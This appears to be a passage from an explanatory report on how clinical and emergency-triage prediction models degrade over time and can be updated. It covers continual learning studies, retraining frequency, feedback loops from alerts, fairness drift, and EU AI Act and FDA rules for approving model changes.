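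The study's confidence intervals offer another clue. Ferri and colleagues calculated them from the spread of the yearly averages, and for continual fine-tuning that spread is very small. It implies that even the versions trained only on calls from 2009 to 2012 averaged about 0.67 or more on later years. If so, most of the improvement over the static model came before the updated model had seen any call from the new information system. It may have come from extra years of old data or from different training settings, rather than from adapting to the change. (The same intervals are the basis for the study's claims of statistical significance. They treat the yearly averages as independent, although many of the same test years appear in several of them, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.)

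The model trained afresh each year is also a useful comparison because, like the static model, it learned from one year of calls. Its F1 on later years was 0.674, compared with 0.648 for the static model, which suggests that recent data helped. But the static model, from 2009, had a higher AUC, at 0.811 compared with 0.780.

Forgetting was mild. On earlier years, continual fine-tuning scored 0.687 and the static model 0.689, a difference well within the margin of error. Cumulative training scored highest of the realistic strategies on those years, at 0.696, but had no such advantage on later years. For a dispatch centre, performance on earlier years matters only if old patterns return, as they might in an influenza season or after a protocol change is reversed.

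Ferri and colleagues also compared the continually fine-tuned model with the service's own triage protocol. The model was more accurate in judging whether a call was life-threatening for most of the common severe diagnoses, but the protocol was slightly better for some of the common mild ones. This result is more encouraging for the service than the comparison between strategies, although it supports using a text model more than updating one.

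### When the questions themselves change

A model can read a new phrase in free text without any change to its design, but changes to structured fields are harder to handle. When the Valencia service revised its triage questions, it replaced some fields with new ones, and a model with fixed inputs could not take in the new answers.

In *Deep continual multitask out-of-hospital incident severity assessment from changing clinical features*, Ferri, Sáez and colleagues (2026) studied this problem on 1,414,575 events. They designed a network that accepts any number of fields in any order and compared three ways of handling new fields. The network could permanently treat a new field as "unknown", give it its own entry once it became common enough, or convert its name into words and use a language model's existing knowledge of those words. Adding entries worked best overall. For updating the weights,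 continual fine-tuning and cumulative training gave similar results, and starting afresh each year was generally worse.

The test was closer to real use than the one on free text, because the researchers trained each model on data up to one period and tested it on the next. Compared with a model that was never updated, the best versions improved F1 by up to 4.4 percentage points for identifying life-threatening calls and by up to 11 points for predicting how long a response could wait. For a third task, deciding whether a call belonged to the emergency service or to primary care, the never-updated model mostly performed about as well as the updated ones.

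However, the model that was never updated was an earlier network with a different design, which read the fields in sequence. The gains therefore reflect both the updating and the better network. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to freeze the new network after 2012 and test it on the same calls.

The researchers also suggest that old data can do harm, because cases from before a shift may act as noise. Cumulative training used the most data but did not always do best.

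The group has since combined several kinds of call data with continual learning in *An end-to-end solution for out-of-hospital emergency medical dispatch triage* (*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, 2025). ESMARTCITY reported in 2019 that putting an early version of the Valencian classifier into service would take about a year, partly to train staff. ITACA's *BSDLab researchers develop a new Artificial Intelligence tool* announces a tool that prioritises medical emergency cases for review. Health staff carry out that review, according to Diari València's *New AI to Improve 112 Call Management*, so a faulty update would do less harm than if the model dispatched ambulances by itself.

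### Small add-ons that learn quickly

Developers can freeze a model's weights and attach small trainable modules called adapters. If an update goes wrong, they can remove the adapters to restore the original model. Moskalenko and Kharchenko attached adapters to two image-reading networks. In a process called meta-training, they repeatedly disturbed each network, let it adapt for a few steps, and adjusted the adapters so that it would lose less performance and recover faster the next time.

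The main task was to sort small images of skin lesions into seven classes. The researchers simulated a life cycle in four stages, with memory faults or adversarial attacks in the last three. At the end of each stage, they fine-tuned the system on the 10% of images it was least certain about, using the correct labels. Without this feedback, one network's accuracy averaged 63% under memory faults and 67% under attack. Feedback helped, and it helped more when the network had adapters. After an attack, ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the network's accuracy, but the version with adapters and better-calibrated uncertainty ended up slightly more accurate than it started.

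To imitate concept shift, the researchers switched the task from skin lesions to blood cells or tissue slides, with 16 labelled images per class. The adapters raised the resilience score R, the average share of normal performance that the system kept while it adapted. But the meta-training had already included tasks drawn from the same blood and tissue image collections, so the tasks were not entirely new. Hospital data also rarely change as abruptly as a switch from skin to blood, and they often change in ways that no one has trained the system to handle.

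The correct labels were available immediately in this experiment. Moskalenko and Kharchenko call delays in getting labelled data the main problem in adapting to drift, so they want a system to learn from a few cases.

### Preparing a model for change in advance

If updating is slow, a model that does not need it might be better. Guo and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 on intensive-care records from the Boston hospital. For a network trained on patients from 2008–2010, the AUC for sepsis had fallen by 0.09 by 2017–2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, that meant missing about one more case.

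They then trained models on 2008–2016 data with methods designed to withstand change. Some looked for patterns that held in every period, while another gave extra weight to the period with the worst errors. Others also used data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019, without their outcomes, to make the network represent the old and new data similarly. None consistently outperformed ordinary training on the same years.

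Newer data did help. Ordinary training on 2008–2016 data raised the AUC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049 compared with training on 2008–2010 alone. Training on 2017–2019 data raised it by as much as another 0.071, though not for every outcome. The 2017–2019 model was trained on fewer than half as many patients as the 2008–2016 model, so the gain came from newer data rather than more data. The experiment is several years old and used simple networks, so today's foundation models might hold up better.

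### Retraining in emergency departments

Some of the clearest evidence for regular updating comes from models that predict which patients an emergency department will admit. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) replayed five years of children's visits to compare a static model with versions retrained at different intervals.

| | Static model, 2019 | Static model, 2024 | Retrained weekly, 2019 | Retrained weekly, 2024 |
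|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.851 | 0.838 |
| Calibration error | 2.73 | 10.6 | 2.47 | 1.78 |

The static model increasingly underestimated the chance of admission for children at high risk, especially after 2022. Recalibration could have corrected much of this error, but not the 0.053 fall in AUC. Weekly retraining prevented about three-quarters of that fall. This is better evidence for relearning than the F1 scores from Valencia.

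Retraining weekly instead of monthly brought little extra benefit. Over the whole period, the AUC was 0.843 with weekly retraining and 0.844 with monthly, and the difference in calibration was not significant. A hospital that retrains monthly has more time to check each new version.

Similar models elsewhere face similar changes. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a gradient-boosting model on 2016 and 2017 visits to a Western Australian hospital. They found substantial drift in 455,496 further visits over the next six years.

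Models that predict admission are unusually well suited to frequent retraining, because staff record the outcome within hours or days of the prediction. Staff also decide whom to admit, so a retrained model follows local practice as it changes. A manager planning beds needs this, but it may be a drawback when judging how ill a child is, since the model's estimate would fall if a shortage of beds led doctors to admit fewer children.

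### Outcomes that arrive late

Most clinical outcomes take longer to observe. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days and a hospital retrains it every month. If a new treatment arrives on 1 January, the last January patients reach 30 days in early March. The hospital will therefore use the old model for two months before it can train on one full month of new data, and it must then test the retrained model.

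Using incomplete outcomes to save time introduces errors. Suppose that 1,000 patients are admitted on one day and 50 of them will die within 30 days, 30 in the first ten. If developers train the model on day ten and count everyone still alive as a survivor, it will learn a mortality of 3% instead of 5%. If they use only patients whose outcome is final, every case will be a death. Survival analysis, a family of statistical methods for handling incomplete follow-up, avoids both mistakes but cannot supply the outcomes that are still unknown.

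Some of the outcomes a model would learn from are never recorded. Ferri, Sáez and colleagues report in *Deep ensemble multitask classification of emergency medical call incidents combining multimodal data* that about 30% of Valencian records from 2009 to 2012 lacked at least one of the three labels they needed. They kept only calls that had complete follow-up and had been handled by an experienced dispatcher, which left 722,270 of 1,244,624 calls. A system that updated itself from such data would learn mainly from callers whose later care the service could trace, and these callers may differ from the rest.

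Developers can try to update a model without outcome data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of ways to correct failing models, includes test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to new inputs while it is in use. Such methods can respond to a change in the inputs, such as darker images from a new scanner, but not to a pure concept shift. Guo and colleagues also got disappointing results with patients whose outcomes they withheld, which is another reason for caution.

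### Advice that destroys its own evidence

A model that works well can appear inaccurate when doctors act on its alerts and prevent the deaths it predicted. In a hypothetical hospital, 100 patients each month show a pattern that carries a 40% risk of death. A model trained on these patients raises an alert for any risk above 15%. Doctors respond to the alerts with a treatment that prevents four-fifths of the deaths, so 8 patients die instead of 40. Comparing the 40 predicted deaths with the 8 actual deaths would make the model appear to overestimate risk fivefold.

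If the hospital then retrains the model on the latest month, the model assigns the pattern a risk of only 8%. The alerts stop, doctors no longer give the treatment, and deaths return to 40. The next update restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats.

| Month | Data used for training | Predicted risk | Alert | Deaths among the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No model yet | – | No | 40 |
| 2 | Month 1 | 40% | Yes | 8 |
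| 3 | Month 2 | 8% | No | 40 |
| 4 | Month 3 | 40% | Yes | 8 |

Cumulative training only delays the problem. After month 2, the combined data include 48 deaths among 200 patients, a risk of 24%, so the alerts continue. But each month of successful treatment lowers the estimated risk, to 18.7%, then 16%, then 14.4%, and then the alerts stop. Recalibration would fail in the same way because it also compares predictions with outcomes that the alerts have changed.

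The model must estimate the risk without treatment, so the hospital has to record which alerts staff saw and what they did next. Suppose doctors act on 80 of the 100 alerts. About 8 of the 20 untreated patients will die, which gives an estimate of the original risk, 40%. This works only if the untreated patients are otherwise like the treated ones. If doctors ignored the alerts for patients who looked well, the estimate will be too low. If doctors act on every alert, there are no untreated patients, and the hospital has to rely on data from before the alerts began or withhold some alerts at random. Withholding alerts is hard to justify once the treatment is known to work.

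The choice of label affects how serious the problem is. If an ambulance arrives in time, the records still show a heart attack, so good advice distorts a label based on diagnosis less than one based on death. Labels based on procedures are riskier. The records behind the Valencian labels include whether a patient was intubated. If only advanced ambulance crews can intubate, sending one makes this evidence of an emergency more likely to appear. Following the model's advice would then make it seem correct, as can happen with sepsis alerts.

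### Better on average, worse for some

An update that improves a model's overall figures, even a recalibration, can still harm a group of patients. Suppose a model predicts 90 deaths among 900 patients in group A, where 117 die, and 20 deaths among 100 patients in group B, where 15 die. Overall it predicts 110 deaths and 132 occur, so the hospital raises every predicted risk by a fifth. The predicted total now matches the actual total, but the prediction for group B rises to 24 deaths, further from the actual 15.

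| | Predicted before update | Predicted after update | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90 | 108 | 117 |
| Group B | 20 | 24 | 15 |
| Everyone | 110 | 132 | 132 |

The total is now exactly right and group A's predictions are more accurate, but the model overestimates the risk in group B by 60%, up from 33%. Group B patients will receive more false alerts because of a correction that group A needed.

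*Emerging algorithmic bias*, a 2025 study, calls changes of this kind over time "fairness drift". The researchers trained random forests on data from 2013 operations to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. Through 2023, they monitored the models' performance and updated them for the whole population at once, because that is current practice.

A separate intercept for each group would solve the problem in the table, but small groups provide little data to estimate one. With 100 patients and a true risk of 15%, chance alone can produce about 8 to 22 deaths. If a hospital corrected group B every month, it would often be reacting to random variation, but waiting for a year's data would leave the error in place for a year. One compromise is to estimate a correction for each group and shrink it towards the overall correction, shrinking it less as the group's data accumulate.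 Before switching to an updated model, the hospital can run both versions on the same recent patients and compare their errors in each group.

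## Who may change a medical model after approval?

A regulator approves a medical product based on evidence about one version. That suits a frozen model, because patients get the same software the regulator assessed. Once someone retrains the model, the test results in the approval file are for software that is no longer in use. Even an improvement can have effects that the first assessment could not have revealed. The later version of the mammography software from the Swedish trial had a higher AUC, but it moved 35 cancers out of the top risk category.

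The EU's AI Act and American guidance both let a maker describe future changes to a model when it first applies for approval. Assessors check that description along with the product, and later changes that fit it need no new approval.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act of 2024 has detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for ambulances or triage emergency patients are also high-risk (text of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

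Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires training and test data to be representative and, as far as possible, "free of errors and complete". The standard depends on the system's purpose, and the data must also reflect the setting where staff will use the system. Curation can make data complete but unrepresentative, for example by deleting the 200 sickest patients from a table of 1,000 because their records have gaps. A dataset that keeps its gaps and flags them could plausibly comply.

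Developers must also state what they assume the data measure. The developers of the first Epic sepsis model would have had to state their assumption that a billing code and an antibiotic order marked the onset of sepsis, and someone might then have objected. Data used for retraining are also training data, so a system that updates itself would presumably have to run all these checks automatically.

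Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It suggests measures such as backup or fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning, developers must remove or reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, when an alert prevents a death, training on that outcome can lead the model to rate similar patients as low-risk.

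Makers must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. If the instructions give a sensitivity of 80% and a year of updates lowers it to 76%, clinicians are relying on a figure that is no longer true. A maker that plans to update a model must therefore plan to update the instructions too.

Article 43 of the Act requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure that checks whether it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the maker determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds the condition that the assessment must have covered the change. Under the recital, changes such as a new operating system or software architecture may turn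 a product into a new one, and a new intended purpose always does.

The Act therefore permits a model that updates itself. A maker could describe a monthly recalibration in advance, including the data it will use, the limits on each adjustment and the tests required beforehand. The maker could not use the same description to extend the model from adults to children.

To learn whether an update has harmed one ethnic group, developers need to know which patients belong to it. The July 2026 amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) let hospitals as well as developers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias, provided that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias, which is poorly suited to a model that needs the same check after every update.

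Sáez and colleagues also point to the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health records. The draft regulation they discuss provides for labels on the quality and usefulness of datasets. These labels could help developers choose training data, but a good label is not evidence that a model trained on the dataset is safe.

### Two sets of rules and several dates

Medical devices also have their own EU regulations, which already apply. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed taking devices out of the AI Act's full scope. Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal in May 2026, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz's guide *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. However, they postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and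 set the following dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers can skip the overlapping part of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements begin for emergency-call and triage systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements begin for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

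In late 2026, device law governs changes to medical AI in Europe. Makers can prepare for the AI Act's exemption for planned changes but cannot use it yet.

When the requirements begin, a notified body (an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check products) will assess a device against both the AI Act and device law in one procedure, but each law will keep its own test for later changes. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) is official guidance on how the two laws fit together. A summary by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, also titled *MDCG 2025-6*, explains that a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under device law. A planned recalibration could therefore be exempt under one law but need review under the other. In *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA*, the law firm Bird & Bird expects the two tests to be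 hard to align.

A pending reform of device law could narrow this gap. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would let a manufacturer and its notified body agree on a plan for changes in advance. The manufacturer could then make the agreed changes without asking again, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the Commission intends this for AI software, among other products.

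Parliament's health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the member states' version of the reform would mean fewer independent checks. Its members are paid to carry out such checks, so it has an interest in the outcome.

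A substantial change to a dispatch model may not need approval from anyone outside the company. Sáez and colleagues class the triage system in the student's case as high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act, which includes emergency calls. Article 43 lets the maker of such a system carry out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. If the system is also a medical device, the device procedure applies instead, so the need for outside approval may depend on whether the model counts as a device.

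The rules for older systems give makers a reason not to update their products. A device on the market before August 2028 stays outside the high-risk requirements until its maker significantly changes its design, and the exemption also covers new copies of the same model. A sepsis model that is never updated could therefore remain exempt for years, while a competing model retrained every month might lose the exemption. That depends largely on whether new weights in an otherwise identical model count as a design change, and a cautious maker may avoid retraining rather than take the risk. The 2030 deadline limits this advantage only for systems intended for public authorities, which presumably include a regional emergency service.

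### Change plans in the United States

Makers of medical devices in the United States generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before they significantly change a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. They can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which it issued in August 2025, eight months after an earlier final version.

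A predetermined change control plan has three parts: a description of the changes; the methods for developing, testing and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). If the FDA authorises the device together with its plan, the maker can introduce each covered change without a new application. The guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). It describes what the agency expects of makers but, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out, is not legally binding.

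A plan for an imaginary sepsis model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Changes | Reset each hospital's alert threshold every quarter. Retrain the weights once a year, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis. |
| Methods | Run the old and new versions unseen on the same recent patients. Count only predictions made before treatment began. Require a sensitivity of at least 60%, no more false alerts than before, and no clear loss for any age group, sex or ethnic group. A named person releases the update and can restore the old version. |
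| Impact | Expected benefit: fewer false alerts where the mix of patients has changed. Main risks: missed cases in small groups, and labels that earlier alerts have influenced. |
| Outside the plan | Children, new inputs, a new definition of sepsis, or advice on treatment. |

The hard part is showing that an update has passed. If 300 patients in the test have sepsis and the model catches 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 66%. Sepsis occurs in 1.8% of MetroHealth's visits, so finding 300 cases at that rate takes about 16,700 visits. An ethnic group that accounts for a tenth of the cases contributes only 30, and its interval runs from 42% to 78%. The model's detection rate for that group could fall by ten percentage points without the test showing it. A maker can pool results from many hospitals, but then a decline at one of them is easier to overlook.

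Under such a plan, the FDA approves a procedure, and the maker certifies that it followed that procedure for each new version. The FDA does not examine later versions before their release, so the quality of the tests in the plan matters more than the quality of the first model.

### Many small approved changes

A model can become much worse over a series of updates even if each update passes. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.86 at approval, and its plan allows any update that lowers the AUC by no more than 0.01 from the previous version. If each monthly update lowers it by 0.008, all twelve updates in the first year pass, and the AUC falls to 0.764. Statisticians call this biocreep in drug trials, where each new drug may only have to be not much worse than the last.

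No maker would do this on purpose, but a loss of 0.008 in AUC is easy to miss. With 300 sepsis cases, chance alone can move a measured AUC of 0.86 by nearly 0.03 either way. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

The obvious remedy is to compare every update with something that does not move, but each choice of yardstick has a weakness.

| The new version must be | Weakness |
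|---|---|
| Almost as good as the previous version | Small losses add up |
| Almost as good as the first approved version, on the same recent patients | The test gets easier as the first version goes out of date |
| Above a fixed AUC, such as 0.85 | The result depends on which patients are in the test |

The second test can become lax, as the paediatric admission model shows. By 2024 its static version had declined so far that an update with an AUC of 0.80 would have passed, although weekly retraining had reached 0.838. Changes in the mix of patients can distort the third test. The second Epic sepsis model had a much lower AUC among admitted patients than across all visits, so its AUC would drop at a hospital that sent fewer people home, even with no fault in the model.

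A plan can require all three tests, which would catch the twelve-step decline at the second update. It can also expire after a set number of changes, so that assessors review the accumulated result. Neither the AI Act's exemption nor the three-part structure of an FDA plan guarantees such a limit, so the maker has to propose it or the assessor has to insist on it.

### Should a system certify its own updates?

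Sáez and colleagues want to go beyond planned changes. In their hypothetical dispatch centre, the document explaining why the model needed retraining on resistant infections is enough for "self-conformance", so the update needs no outside assessment.

Much of this example would fit a change plan. The maker could write that the model will retrain whenever its sensitivity for any age group falls by five points, and specify the tests that the new version must pass, without having to foresee resistant infections. Sáez and colleagues cite the exemption for planned changes. Their proposal matters mainly for updates that nobody planned, such as adding a question about a symptom not previously linked to an emergency.

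Self-certification is easiest to justify in a fast epidemic. Suppose a new disease causes a dispatch model to miss two emergencies a day that an updated model would catch, and an outside review takes 90 days. Waiting for the review would mean 180 missed emergencies. If the centre installs the update at once and it is faulty, causing two extra misses a day until monitoring reveals the fault after 30 days, the result is 60 extra missed emergencies. On these figures, immediate release is better unless the chance of a faulty update exceeds 75%, even if the review would have caught every fault.

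Immediate release is harder to justify if faults are worse or harder to detect. If a faulty update causes ten extra missed emergencies a day and nobody notices for 90 days, it causes 900 in total. Immediate release is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below about 17%. The safety of self-certification therefore depends on monitoring, which is slow when outcomes arrive late. An epidemic also makes faults more likely, because developers have few confirmed cases to learn from.

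The proposed document is a weak safeguard on its own, because an update can be well justified and still be a bad one. The hospital that raised every predicted risk by a fifth had a true justification that any clinician could have understood, yet the update made predictions for group B worse. A written reason does give clinicians a chance to object to a foolish change. But if the software that made the update also writes the reason, and nobody has to read the document before the update goes live, there is no independent check.

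Test results would be better evidence than an explanation. A regulator could allow an unplanned update in an emergency if the new version passed predefined tests on data from recent patients. The permission could lapse after, say, 60 days unless an outside body confirmed it. This would keep most of the speed. It is also closer to the American Medical Informatics Association's recommendations, which Sáez and colleagues cite, to plan the criteria for retraining, evaluate the system on site and monitor it afterwards.

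### Reactions that need no new approval

A manufacturer can build warnings, questions and abstention into a system before its first assessment. These features are then part of the approved product, so using them does not change anything the assessors checked.

A fixed rejection rule can still respond to changes in the data. The heart-rhythm models rejected far more recordings from elsewhere than familiar ones, with no change to the software. But if the maker loosens the threshold because the extra rejections overwhelm staff, more doubtful predictions will reach clinicians, so the maker should include that adjustment in its change plan.

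Built-in reactions also weaken the argument from epidemics, because a centre can stop relying on the old model while it waits for a review. It can switch the model off for breathless callers, or treat all their calls as life-threatening for a few weeks. If that caught three-quarters of the emergencies in the example, 45 would be missed during a 90-day review instead of 180, though false alarms would tie up ambulances.

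The question about medication that might have helped the student could have been in the first version too, with no change after approval.
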